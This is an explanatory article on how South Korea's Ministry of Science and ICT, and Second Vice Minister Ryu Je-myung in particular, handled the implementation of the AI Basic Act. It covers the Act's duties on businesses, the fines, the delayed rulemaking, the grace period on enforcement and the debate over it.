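# Ryu Je-myung's statements on implementing South Korea's AI Basic Act

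## The AI Basic Act and Ryu Je-myung's office

Ryu Je-myung (류제명) has been South Korea's Second Vice Minister of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) since June 2025. He spoke for the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) on how it would carry out the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on artificial intelligence. His statements mattered because the National Assembly had left much of the Act's practical content to rules that MSIT had not yet written. In mid-2025, companies knew they would soon have certain duties under the Act, but they often could not tell whether those duties covered their own systems or what would count as compliance.

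### How the Act came about

Lawmakers first introduced a bill of this kind in July 2020, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies. The Assembly that took its seats in May 2024 produced 19 AI bills within months. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note to clients from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim on the Act's passage, lists five bills from the party then in government, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides together.

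The Assembly's science and ICT committee merged all 19 bills into one text and approved it unanimously on 26 November 2024, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 December and the full Assembly on 26 December. Between the first and last of these votes, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, describes overwhelming support for the bill from both sides despite the turmoil. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, with the year in between meant for writing the missing rules.

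The Act is an industrial policy as much as a regulation. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from an American technology think tank, calls South Korea the first country to combine national AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation in a single statute. The report also criticises the regulatory part, calling its mandates blunt. According to the official English table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the amended Act has seventeen articles on developing AI technology and the AI industry, covering subjects such as training data, data centres, start-ups and help for small firms. The chapter on ethics and trust has ten articles. The first four cover ethics principles, voluntary ethics committees and government support for certification, and the other six, 31 to 36, set out the duties of businesses. Nearly all of the later dispute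 is about these six articles and articles 40 and 43, through which MSIT enforces them.

### What businesses must do

The duties fall on businesses that develop and supply AI, and on those that build someone else's AI into their own products or services. Cooley, an American law firm, warns its clients that neither category matches the "provider" and "deployer" of the European Union's AI Act, and that the Korean law also covers AI systems abroad if they affect users or markets in South Korea. The Korean law is milder in one respect. The EU bans some uses of AI outright, but Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) notes that the Korean Act bans none.

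Article 31 sets out a three-part transparency duty. A business that offers a product or service based on generative AI (AI that produces text, sound, images or video) or on high-impact AI must notify users in advance that it uses AI. Output from generative AI must carry a label. If the output is sound, an image or video that is hard to tell from the real thing, the business must make its artificial origin clear. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, a legal guide, explains that for artistic or creative works the notice may take a form that does not spoil their display or enjoyment. Businesses can also skip some or all of the notices and labels where the use of AI is obvious, or where they use the AI only for internal work, according to Shin & Kim's later guide to the rules in force.

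Article 32 sets safety requirements only for what the ministry calls high-performance AI, meaning systems whose training took more computation than a threshold in the enforcement decree. MSIT's draft sets that threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of the system's life, maintain a system for monitoring and managing those risks, and send the results to the minister.

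Articles 33 to 35 deal with high-impact AI. The definition in Article 2 has two conditions, and a system must meet both. It must be capable of significantly affecting human life, safety or fundamental rights, and someone must be using it in a listed area. In the English translation published by a Georgetown University research centre, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the list has ten named areas:

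- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments that weigh heavily on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

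An eleventh item lets the government add further areas by decree.

Under Article 33, a business must first determine whether its AI is high-impact, and it can ask the minister to confirm. If the AI is high-impact, Article 34 imposes the heaviest duties in the Act: a risk management plan, a way of explaining the system's results (with an overview of its training data), a user protection plan, human oversight, and records of these measures. Article 35 only requires a business to "endeavor" to assess in advance how its high-impact AI could affect people's fundamental rights. Businesses have a commercial incentive to do so, because public bodies buying high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed.

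Article 36 requires foreign companies with no office in South Korea to appoint a domestic representative if they are above certain sizes, which the decree defines by revenue and number of users. This person or firm files the safety results under Article 32, asks MSIT for confirmations under Article 33 and supports the measures that Article 34 requires.

### Investigations and fines

Article 40 lets the minister open a fact-finding investigation when he learns of a violation, suspects one, or receives a report or complaint. MSIT can then demand material from the company and inspect its premises. According to Shin & Kim, these investigations cover the labelling of AI output, the safety duties for high-performance AI, and the duties for high-impact AI. If the minister finds a violation, he can order the company to stop or correct it.

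Fines come under Article 43. They are administrative fines (과태료), money penalties outside the criminal law, and the ceiling is 30 million won, or about US$21,000. Shin & Kim list three violations that can lead to one:

- failing to give users advance notice that a product or service uses AI (Article 31)
- failing, as a foreign company above the thresholds, to appoint a domestic representative (Article 36)
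- failing to obey an order to stop or correct a violation after an investigation (Article 40)

Cooley's list also includes refusing a government inspection, but Shin & Kim's does not, so the firms differ on whether MSIT can fine a company for that alone.

Most of the Act's duties do not carry an immediate fine. A company that fails to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot risks a fine at once. But if it only leaves the label off a generated image, the minister can only order it to add the label, and the company can be fined only if it ignores the order. The same applies to an operator of high-performance AI that has no risk management system, or a lender whose credit-scoring AI has no human oversight. Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, a lawyer's explanation for start-ups, describes this sequence of investigation, order and fine. Impact assessment falls outside the sequence, because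 Shin & Kim does not name Article 35 among the subjects of investigation.

For most violations, then, a company would first face an investigation. A grace period that covers only fines would still allow investigations, which is one reason whether to delay them became a separate dispute.

### The order of rules

Korean law arranges the rules under the Act in layers, and it is harder to change the upper ones.

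| Rule | Who can change it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The National Assembly, by vote | The duties, the finable violations and the 30 million won ceiling |
| Enforcement decree | The President, after the Cabinet has considered MSIT's draft | Thresholds, exceptions and procedures that the Act delegates |
| Notice (고시) | The minister | Technical detail that the Act or the decree delegates |
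| Guideline | MSIT | Explanations and examples of how to comply |

The first three bind companies, as long as each stays within what the layer above it allows. A guideline does not bind them in the same way, but a company that wants to know how MSIT interprets a duty will look there first, and MSIT can rewrite it without anyone else's approval. Labelling shows how the layers fit together. Article 31(2) of the Act requires a label on generated output. According to Shin & Kim's summary, Article 23(2) of the decree lets a company choose between a mark that people can perceive and one that only machines can read, but a company that chooses the machine-readable mark must also give a text or voice notice at least once.

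To make or amend a decree, the ministry in charge writes a draft and publishes it for comment. The Administrative Procedures Act normally requires a comment period of at least 40 days. Anyone may comment, and the ministry must take the comments into account and tell those who sent them the outcome. The Ministry of Government Legislation then checks the wording, the Cabinet deliberates, and the President issues the decree. MSIT took comments on its draft from 12 November to 22 December 2025, according to its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. The period met the 40-day minimum exactly and ended one month before the Act took effect.

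A later amendment shows how much room the Assembly leaves to the ministry. The Assembly passed it on 30 December 2025, before the Act was in force. The parts that needed no further detail applied from 22 January 2026. The rest had to wait until 21 July for a matching change to the decree, which MSIT put out for comment on 21 May, as Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reports. One change requires the government, when it makes policy, to hear the views of people who have difficulty using AI products and services. The Assembly set that principle, and MSIT proposed in the draft decree that these people should include job-seekers, farmers, fishers, women whose careers had been interrupted and employees of small firms outside the capital region.

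The ministry used the same discretion over the duties on businesses. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article, has a part on how MSIT "recalibrated" the Act through rulemaking, including how it handled what the article describes as drafting errors in the transparency provisions. MSIT could decide in a decree or guideline how much a duty would require of a company, but it could not delete the duty, add to the list of finable violations or raise the maximum fine. Only the National Assembly could make those changes, so an official could not guarantee them.

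### The change of government and Ryu's appointment

Most of the people who had to write these rules had not pushed the bill through. Yoo Sang-im, the minister at the time of the vote, said that day that enactment was "not the end but the beginning", according to Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. Yoon Suk Yeol then lost the presidency, and Lee Jae-myung won the election of June 2025. Lee's Democratic Party had been the main opposition party when the Assembly merged the bills, so the new government inherited a law that its own party had helped to write.

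In June Lee chose Ha Jung-woo for a new post of senior presidential secretary for AI, and on 23 June he nominated Bae Kyung-hoon as minister. Ahn (2025) reported in *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership* that both came from industry, where Bae had run LG AI Research and Ha had run the AI centre of the internet company Naver. Ryu was appointed on 29 June. The presidential spokesperson, Kang Yoo-jung, said that Ryu was the right person to work with Bae and Ha on AI policy and to lead on issues that cut across ministries.

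Ryu was the career official of the three. Asia Business Daily's *[Profile] Ryu Jemyung Appointed as 2nd Vice Minister of Science and ICT* lists posts in software, radio, network and ICT industry policy, and two in regulatory reform and legal affairs, one of them at the Korea Communications Commission. In 2021 he was the ministry's director general for AI policy. Under Yoon he held a leading post at the Digital Platform Government Committee, a presidential body that worked on bringing AI into public administration. He had worked on AI policy under governments of both parties before he had to explain this law.

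MSIT has two vice ministers. Gu Hyeok-chae, the first vice minister since July 2025, oversees science and research. Ryu, the second vice minister, oversees telecommunications, networks, security and AI, including the AI Basic Act. But the Act gives its powers to the minister, Bae, who confirms that a system is high-impact, opens investigations, issues orders and imposes fines. Ryu could state the ministry's position and oversee the drafting of the rules, but could not settle them on his own authority.

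Ryu gave an early sign of his leanings on AI regulation in his inaugural address on 30 June 2025. Most of the address was about computing infrastructure and investment, but Asia Business Daily's *Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung of Science and ICT* reports that he also promised to "rationalize" AI regulation so that unnecessary rules would not set back companies' AI development. He did not say which rules he thought unnecessary.

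## What Ryu said in 2025 and the position he spoke for

On the day of that address, reporters asked Ryu about revising the Act, including whether to suspend its rules on high-impact AI. "It is true that some are calling for a suspension of regulations," he answered, according to the English version of Asia Business Daily's *Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung Stresses "National AI Self-Reliance"*. He said it was uncertain whether Bae, then the nominee, would take a position at his confirmation hearing, and that discussions at the National Policy Planning Committee, which was drawing up the new government's programme, would settle the issue.

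Ryu chaired a roundtable with AI companies in Seoul on 8 July. Yoo Hanjoo, who runs a digital healthcare lab at Naver Cloud, told him that the Act lacked a principle of regulating after implementation, and that this blocked experiments. Asia Business Daily's *AI Must Go Beyond Models to Industry* reports only a general reply from Ryu, which did not mention the Act. He said the government was making AI a core national agenda item and that he would do his best to see "voices from the field" reflected in policy.

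### The seminar of 8 August

Ryu said more a month later, at a seminar on the Act at the National Assembly. The Korea Legislation Research Institute was one of the hosts. He told reporters there that work on the subordinate rules was "almost complete", and that the ministry would soon disclose them and collect public feedback, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jemyung Ryu, Vice Minister of Science and ICT*. The newspaper lists six kinds of document in the package:

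- the enforcement decree
- guidelines on the standards for high-impact AI, with examples
- a notice and guidelines on the responsibilities of businesses that operate high-impact AI
- a notice and guidelines on the safety duties
- guidelines on transparency
- guidelines on assessing how AI affects fundamental rights

In congratulatory remarks to the seminar, Ryu also said the Act and its rules would help South Korea's AI companies grow and innovate, draw in private money and let the public use AI with trust. Most of that is economic policy, as is much of the Act. Attendees also wanted to know whether the ministry would relax the standards for high-impact AI, the inspections and fines, and the labelling of AI output. Asia Business Daily reports no answer from Ryu on any of these.

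Wonjun Jeong, head of the host institute's AI legislation team, objected to part of the package. Jeong argued that the standards for high-impact AI were too important to leave to guidelines and should be in legislation, because they help decide whether the Act applies to a system at all. The objection has some merit, since a company that plans around a guideline has little protection if the ministry changes its mind.

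### Commitments that came from others

A grace period and minimum regulation sum up the ministry's position in 2025. Asia Business Daily's reports of what Ryu said that June, July and August include no commitment to either.

Ryu came closest to taking a position on the grace period in his answer of 30 June, but he promised nothing. His ministry had already gone further. On 18 June, eleven days before Ryu's appointment, the MLex article *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time* (Yoo, 2025) described a ministry report to the new president's planning team, which said that MSIT might suspend the fines for a time and write the detailed rules so that the law would heavily favour AI development. At his hearing on 14 July, Bae backed revising the Act to suspend fines, as *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision* (Yoo, 2025) reported.

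The firmer commitments that autumn also came from Bae or ministry documents. At a parliamentary audit on 29 October, Bae said the government was considering a grace period for fact-finding investigations as well, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised at least a year without fines in its 12 November release on the draft decree.

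The ministry was promising "minimum regulation" before either Ryu or Lee Jae-myung took office. *South Korea's AI decrees to have minimum regulations, minister reaffirms* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Yoo Sang-im, minister under the previous government, reaffirmed this position on 7 April 2025, days after President Yoon's removal from office. In September, a ministry official promised to implement "only the minimum necessary regulations", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, which does not name the official. The closest Ryu came was promising in his inaugural address to "rationalize" AI regulation. The two promises may not differ much in practice, because both leave the ministry to judge which rules are necessary, but companies could hold the ministry to the "minimum" wording, which was not Ryu's.

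### The timetable and its delays

Ryu gave no date for "soon". The press expected the rules before the end of August, but MSIT presented the draft decree on 8 September, exactly a month after the seminar, at a meeting of the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body. Two draft notices and five draft guidelines followed on 17 September. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) lists their subjects, which match those of the August package one for one. "Almost complete" was therefore a fair description of the drafts, but less so of the decisions behind them, because the September decree still did not specify how long the period before fines would last.

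The longer delay began before Ryu arrived. The ministry's January 2025 work plan scheduled the subordinate rules for the first half of the year, according to Shin & Kim's *과학기술정보통신부, 2025년 업무계획 발표* (2025). Accounts differ on what the ministry had promised by the end of June. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported in April that the government would finalise the decree by then. Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, says the ministry promised only drafts by that date and missed the deadline. On Lee's account, the ministry was ten weeks late. If it had promised a finished decree, it was at least almost six months late, because comments on the draft did not close until 22 December.

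The reason for the delay is not very clear. Asia Business Daily attributes it to "internal coordination and other reasons". In April, an executive who handles government relations for a Korean technology company told the newspaper that a single official in the ministry's AI policy division was struggling to write the decree alone (*Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law*). This is only one lobbyist's account. In September, the ministry cited a task force of more than 80 private-sector experts and 74 meetings to collect opinions, but those figures cover consultation, and one person could still have been doing the drafting. The change of government must have caused some delay too, since a presidential election fell in the month of the deadline and a new minister followed, though the newspaper does not mention it.

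The schedule slipped again in the autumn. In September the ministry planned to publish the decree for formal comment in October and complete it by the end of the year, but the formal notice did not come until 12 November. By then the draft reflected the views of industry, civic groups, experts and other ministries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*.

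| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the draft decree | End of June 2025, on Lee's account | 8 September 2025 |
| Release of the draft notices and guidelines | "Soon" (Ryu, 8 August) | 17 September 2025 |
| Start of formal comment on the decree | October 2025 | 12 November 2025 |
| Final decree | End of June 2025, on the April account; later, end of 2025 | After comments closed on 22 December 2025 |

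Comments closed with nine days left in the year to consider them, check the wording and take the decree to the Cabinet. Lee's chronology ends with the November draft, so it does not show whether the ministry met its year-end target. The decree was in effect in 2026, when the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, cited its thresholds for foreign companies.

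### The complaint about preparation time

At the August seminar, Sunmin Park, an executive director of Google Korea, said companies would have only four months to prepare even if the details of the delayed rules came out that month. Cloud companies in particular faced so much new material that they reportedly needed at least a year. Park also expressed deep concern about how to handle contracts and compliance. Asia Business Daily reports no reply from Ryu or anyone else.

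Park's estimate of the time left was slightly low at the time, since the Act was five and a half months from taking effect. It was about right by 17 September, when the draft guidelines appeared, four months and five days before the Act took effect on 22 January. A company that waited for the formal version of the decree had 71 days left after the November notice, and one that waited for the final text had a month at most.

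Small companies said much the same as Google, which is large, has many lawyers and could be suspected of simply wanting a delay. Startup Alliance, a support organisation for start-ups, surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups in December 2025, and 98% did not feel ready to comply, according to Lee. Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* reports that the organisation discussed the results at the National Assembly on 6 January 2026, about two weeks before the Act took effect. The sample is small, the companies were judging themselves, and some of those that felt unready may have had few duties under the Act, but these limits probably don't fully explain a figure as high as 98%.

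The government responded, in effect, with the grace period. Lee writes that South Korea included it in response to calls for more time, and because the European Union had run into delays with its own AI law. The grace period addressed only part of Park's complaint. The duties still applied from 22 January 2026, so a cloud company signing a contract for that year had to work out with its customer which of them would carry each duty, whether or not the ministry meant to fine anyone.

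### Why the ministry wanted few duties

Several officials contributed to the ministry's case for starting with few duties and plenty of guidance. The first argument, national self-reliance, came from Ryu himself. On 30 June 2025 he said there was "a huge difference between countries with national self-reliance and those without". He thought South Korea had to develop its own capability in any technology important enough to determine the country's future, whatever it took, without becoming subordinate to the big foreign companies. He wanted the government to act as a catalyst for 100 trillion won of investment in AI, much of it private. He was talking about chips and models, and did not tie the argument to the Act. But it bears on the Act because, if the country depends on its companies to catch up, a rule that slows them or frightens off their investors does more harm than it would in a country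 already ahead.

Bae made the catching-up argument explicitly in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety measures could keep up. Bae replied on social media on 16 September that South Korea could not risk slowing down. According to the news site iNews24, he wrote that moderating the pace was a very different matter for a country that was still chasing and had to create new markets than for a leading country. He also wanted brakes that worked, and called the combination of speed and working brakes "speed responsibility" (속도책임). He was discussing the pace of AI development, eight months after the Act took effect, so his argument cannot count as the ministry's stated reason for the decree.

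The ministry defended the rules themselves mostly as a way to reduce uncertainty. Asia Business Daily reported that, in the September draft, the government stressed promotion over regulation and tried to ease companies' worries by specifying who had duties and which systems those duties covered. A company that had already met a similar duty under another law would not have to meet it again. In the early period, the ministry would respond to violations with guidance and corrective orders before fines, to limit confusion in the market. Bae, Kim & Lee call this a "balanced model" and say its drafters drew on legal developments in the United States, the EU and Japan.

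The ministry was also wary of getting ahead of other countries. At a study session for reporters in January 2026, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, said, "This is not about boasting that we are the first in the world". Kim said the ministry was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus", according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

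This case is strongest for companies that build AI models, where South Korea is competing with richer rivals. It is weaker for a bank that buys a credit-scoring system, because requiring human oversight there would hardly slow the national effort. The ministry could answer that Korean developers need such customers, and that customers who fear the law will not buy. That seems plausible, but it would need evidence about how buyers behave.

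The ministry created the bigger difficulty itself. Its approach relies on clear rules and early guidance, but the drafts came only in the last months before the Act took effect. Companies still waiting to learn what their duties were could hardly be reassured that those duties were light.

### Ryu since the Act took effect

Ryu has spoken publicly about the Act since January 2026, at least abroad. On 29 May 2026, he led the South Korean delegation to a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, where he mentioned the Act alongside the country's AI Safety Institute and its international initiatives. According to Digital Today, he told the meeting that countries should advance innovation and trust together and did not have to choose between them. He had said something similar at the seminar the previous August, but this time he gave trust as much weight as innovation.

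He also planned to meet Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, on the same trip. The agenda included cooperation on how the Act should develop. Mistral has an interest in this because the Act can also apply to foreign companies.

Ryu was still second vice minister on 10 September 2026, when the ministry announced that he had met the visiting vice president of Botswana (안, 2026, *류제명 과기 2차관, 보츠와나 부통령과 AI·디지털 협력 방안 논의*). He explained South Korea's main AI policies and asked for support for a global AI hub that the country plans to host.

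## Whether fines and investigations should wait, and for how long

The grace period delays most of the Act's enforcement for at least a year, but not the duties themselves. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a newspaper column by a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, warns companies not to confuse delayed enforcement with delayed duties.

### What the ministry has put off

According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the grace period covers fact-finding investigations, corrective orders and fines, and MSIT will investigate only in very exceptional circumstances, such as a serious social problem involving loss of life or human rights violations. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives the same exceptions but applies them to fines too, so the accounts differ on whether the ministry's policy allows fines in such cases. The ministry could still legally impose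 them, because the grace period is only a policy on how it uses powers that the Act still gives it.

The National Assembly could have amended the Act instead, either by postponing the duties themselves or by keeping them and suspending only Article 43, which lets the minister impose fines. Either change would have bound the minister until a date that only another vote could move. The ministry can extend its own grace period, end it after the minimum year or make an exception to it without asking the Assembly. This gives companies less certainty, but it lets the ministry act during the grace period if somebody dies.

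Some duties are hard to make up later. The Hwawoo column advises companies to write down why they judged a system not to be high-impact, since otherwise they cannot prove that they assessed it. According to Shin & Kim, operators of high-impact AI must also keep documents on their safety measures for five years. A company that doesn't keep these records in 2026 will have gaps when investigations resume.

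### A chatbot with no notice

Hwawoo's *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), an earlier column from the same firm, describes an online shop that connects another company's language model to its customer service chat as a typical business that the Act covers even though it built no AI itself. Suppose such a shop launches its chat in March 2026 without telling customers that AI writes the answers. If the chat window were titled "AI assistant", the shop could argue that the use of AI was obvious and that it owed no further notice. But if the chat had a woman's first name and a photograph, the shop would have broken Article 31.

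Without a grace period, the minister could fine the shop up to 30 million won without first issuing an order. In March 2026 the ministry would normally explain the duty and refer the shop to its Help Desk, which it runs through the Korea Software Industry Association. The shop could comply cheaply by putting the notice on the screen or in the terms of service. If it ignored the advice, though, the ministry could do little else under its own policy until the grace period ended.

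If the chat offers counselling and a user who believed a person was answering takes their own life, the ministry could treat this as an exceptional case, demand the company's records and inspect its premises.

Once the grace period ends, the minister can fine a shop that still gives no notice. It is less clear whether a shop that broke the rule in March and added the notice in June could still face a fine. Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration both describe a delay in enforcement, and neither mentions an amnesty for violations committed during the delay. Such a fine seems unlikely, because the period is meant for guidance and the shop would already have corrected the violation. An amendment could have settled the question.

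### How the policy formed

Proposals for a delay differed in what should wait as well as in how long.

| Date | Who | What would wait | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | Park Seong-ho, Korea Internet Corporations Association | The Act's regulatory parts | Two to three years |
| June 2025 | MSIT, reporting to the new president's planning team | Fines | "Some time" |
| 14 July 2025 | Bae, at his confirmation hearing | Fines, through an amendment | No length reported |
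| 8 September 2025 | MSIT, with the first draft decree | Fines | Undecided |
| 29 October 2025 | Hwang Jeong-a, Democratic Party lawmaker | Fines and investigations, for ventures and start-ups | About three years |
| 29 October 2025 | Bae, in reply to Hwang | Fines, and possibly investigations | More than one year for fines |
| 12 November 2025 | MSIT, with the formal draft decree | Fines | At least one year |
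| By 11 February 2026 | MSIT, as Shin & Kim describe its policy | Fines, corrective orders and investigations | At least one year |

The ministry saw early that it might not need an amendment. In its June report, it said that holding off on fines would have a similar effect to delaying the provision on fines, according to Yoo, who reviewed a copy. By supporting an amendment a month later, Bae went further than the ministry's plan, at least in form.

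By September the government had adopted the ministry's position. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* that MSIT had rejected calls to suspend the Act's regulatory provisions and would instead introduce a grace period on fines. Yoo added that this left trade tensions with the United States possible.

Bae's amendment may have been dropped for lack of time, since the Assembly would have had to pass it in the six months or so before the Act took effect. It would also have reopened a political bargain. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues that MSIT had modelled the Act on the EU's law partly to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers who wanted strict safeguards. The grace period, like the rulemaking Park describes, avoided an amendment, but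 it changes only when the ministry enforces the duties, not what they require.

The November announcement was narrower than the policy now in force. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised at least a year without fines but did not extend the promise to investigations, and said it was still collecting opinions on the length and method. *South Korea unveils draft AI decree* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the decree itself stipulated the suspension of fines, but the ministry described it as a period it planned to operate and did not list it among the decree's main provisions. The policy came to cover investigations over the winter. A Cooley (2026) client note dated 27 January still mentions only fines and gives the period as one year, without the "at least".

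### The dispute over investigations

Some start-ups feared an investigation more than a fine. A complaint is enough to start an investigation, and at a National Assembly hearing in February 2025 critics worried that competitors would file false complaints. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports that the ministry had promised to keep its use of the investigative power to a minimum. Park Seong-ho acknowledged the promise but still asked the government to make sure that investigations did not infringe companies' rights.

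In April 2025 MSIT met small companies and told them that the decree might allow exceptions. The companies wanted the criteria in writing, because officials could otherwise interpret "exceptions" as they pleased. According to Asia Business Daily, a "startup representative" told the meeting that a malicious complaint would tie up staff and could destroy a company without a legal team.

The November draft decree allowed MSIT not to investigate if it already has enough evidence or if the complainant has improper purposes. Only the rule on improper purposes helps a start-up whose rival complains out of spite. The rule on evidence saves the ministry work and could bring a company a corrective order sooner. Judging a complainant's purposes will be difficult, because the ministry has to do it before looking into the complaint, and a self-interested competitor can still be right.

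The grace period makes this argument moot for now, because an ordinary complaint should not lead to an inspection. It also means the ministry learns less about what companies do. Anyone can see whether a chatbot has a notice, and operators of high-impact AI must publish the key parts of their risk management plans and user protection measures. But finding out whether a lender follows its published plan usually takes an investigation, so the delay probably weakens the duties on high-impact AI more than the transparency duty.

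### The case for a longer wait

Park Seong-ho argued in February 2025 that South Korea would be the first country to apply a law of this kind in full, and that starting with the regulatory parts could burden the whole industry. He wanted the promotional parts to go ahead and the rest to follow in phases. Hwang's narrower proposal in October covered only ventures and start-ups. According to Asia Business Daily, she said that about three years without investigations or fines would show that the government was serious about building an AI industry. Lee also mentions an unnamed lawmaker's proposal, which would have delayed implementation of the Act until January 2029.

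Hwang also asked that companies get time to correct a violation before the ministry fines them. The Act already works this way for most violations, because an order comes before the fine, so her change would mainly help companies that fail to notify users or appoint a domestic representative. The change is modest and seems better targeted than three years of general restraint, but adding it to the Act would require a vote.

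She cited the American think tank ITIF in support, but its criticism is not an obvious argument for a longer grace period. ITIF objects that the Act's definitions cover ordinary tools and that its duties require more paperwork rather than checks on how systems perform. Companies would face the same definitions and paperwork after three years unless somebody rewrote them.

Advocates of delay now have a better argument because of the ministry's timetable. MSIT is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, with a target of January 2027 and publication by mid-2027 at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The minimum one-year grace period ends on 22 January 2027. If the ministry began full enforcement the next day, it could investigate companies under criteria it was about to replace.

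That is a good reason to delay enforcing the high-impact duties until companies have had time to read the new guidelines, but it hardly justifies a delay for the shop with the unannounced chatbot, whose duty is easy to understand and cheap to meet. The EU similarly postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, while its duties to disclose chatbots and mark AI-generated content applied from 2 August 2026 as planned, as Hwawoo's column on the online shop notes. Lee also recommends phased enforcement for South Korea instead of an extension for everything.

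### Whether the delay empties the law

Critics on the other side thought even a short delay conceded too much. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, privacy counsel Kyoungsic Min argued that the September draft neutralised the Act by postponing its consequences and narrowing its reach. Min quoted ministry documents that gave the purpose of the grace period as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", although the ministry was publicly refusing a moratorium at the time.

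Min called the grace period "multi-year" while acknowledging that the government had not set its length. The ministry committed on 12 November to at least one year, so the description was premature. Whether it proves correct depends on what happens in 2027.

The argument about deterrence is harder to dismiss. Min regards the maximum fine of 30 million won as nominal even when the ministry does impose it, and Lee agrees that it would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies. The EU's ceiling is 35 million euros. But if the fine is too small to deter a large company, postponing it cannot weaken deterrence much. The ministry's orders should worry such a company more. Cooley points out that the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, and a suspension can lose a company far more than the maximum fine. After Min wrote, the ministry extended the grace period to investigations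 and corrective orders, which made the deterrence argument stronger than it had been in September.

In June 2025, before the South Korean government settled on a grace period, five civil society groups issued a joint statement objecting that it was putting the promotion of AI first, as MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025) reported. The groups, which included the Korean Progressive Network, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and Lawyers for a Democratic Society, proposed measures to protect democracy and human rights. After the November draft, civil society critics called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that it would hurt competitiveness, according to Sangeun Lee's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (2025) in the business daily Hankyung. Civil society critics objected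 to the scope of the rules as well as the delay, so fining companies immediately would not resolve all their objections.

MSIT defends the delay by arguing that companies need the time and promising to help them use it. In the November release it promised expert consulting, money towards the cost of verification, certification and impact assessments, and a support centre, and said the questions the centre received would inform later revisions of the Act and its guidelines. The Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) reports that the support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026. This is a modest sign that some companies are trying to comply without the threat of a fine, though it doesn't show whether companies that never asked are doing the same.

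Other laws continue to apply during the grace period. Min expected the real oversight of AI to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, which has its own enforcement agency. A separate law makes it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes for distribution, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison, according to Lee. These laws cover some of the worst harms, but they do not generally require a shop to say that its chat assistant is a machine, or a lender to have a person oversee its credit-scoring system.

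### Enforcement in 2026 and after the minimum year

The exceptions for loss of life and human rights violations are examples, and the ministry has to decide what else is serious enough. The case of Grok, the AI model of the American company xAI, shows how hard that could be. In January 2026, the month the Act took effect, Grok could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit ones. Lee uses the case to argue that the Act protects such victims poorly, because it would only require a label on the images and impose a fine if the label was missing. On Shin & Kim's reading, even that fine would come only after xAI had disobeyed an order, and the grace period now postpones orders as well. The ministry could still have called it a human rights violation and investigated, but a label would not have addressed the victims' main complaint, which would have been that the images existed.

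Lee's July 2026 overview discusses enforcement at some length but mentions no investigation or fine under the Act. The two August Hwawoo columns, which explain the law to companies, don't mention any either. This is weak evidence that the ministry has kept to its policy, since an inspection or a warning could happen without becoming public.

Lee also left open whether the grace period would run beyond January 2027. The ministry promised a minimum length but no maximum, so the government can extend the period without breaking its promise. The Assembly could also decide the matter itself. 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that Assembly members introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. None of the bills the article describes would change the timing of fines or investigations.

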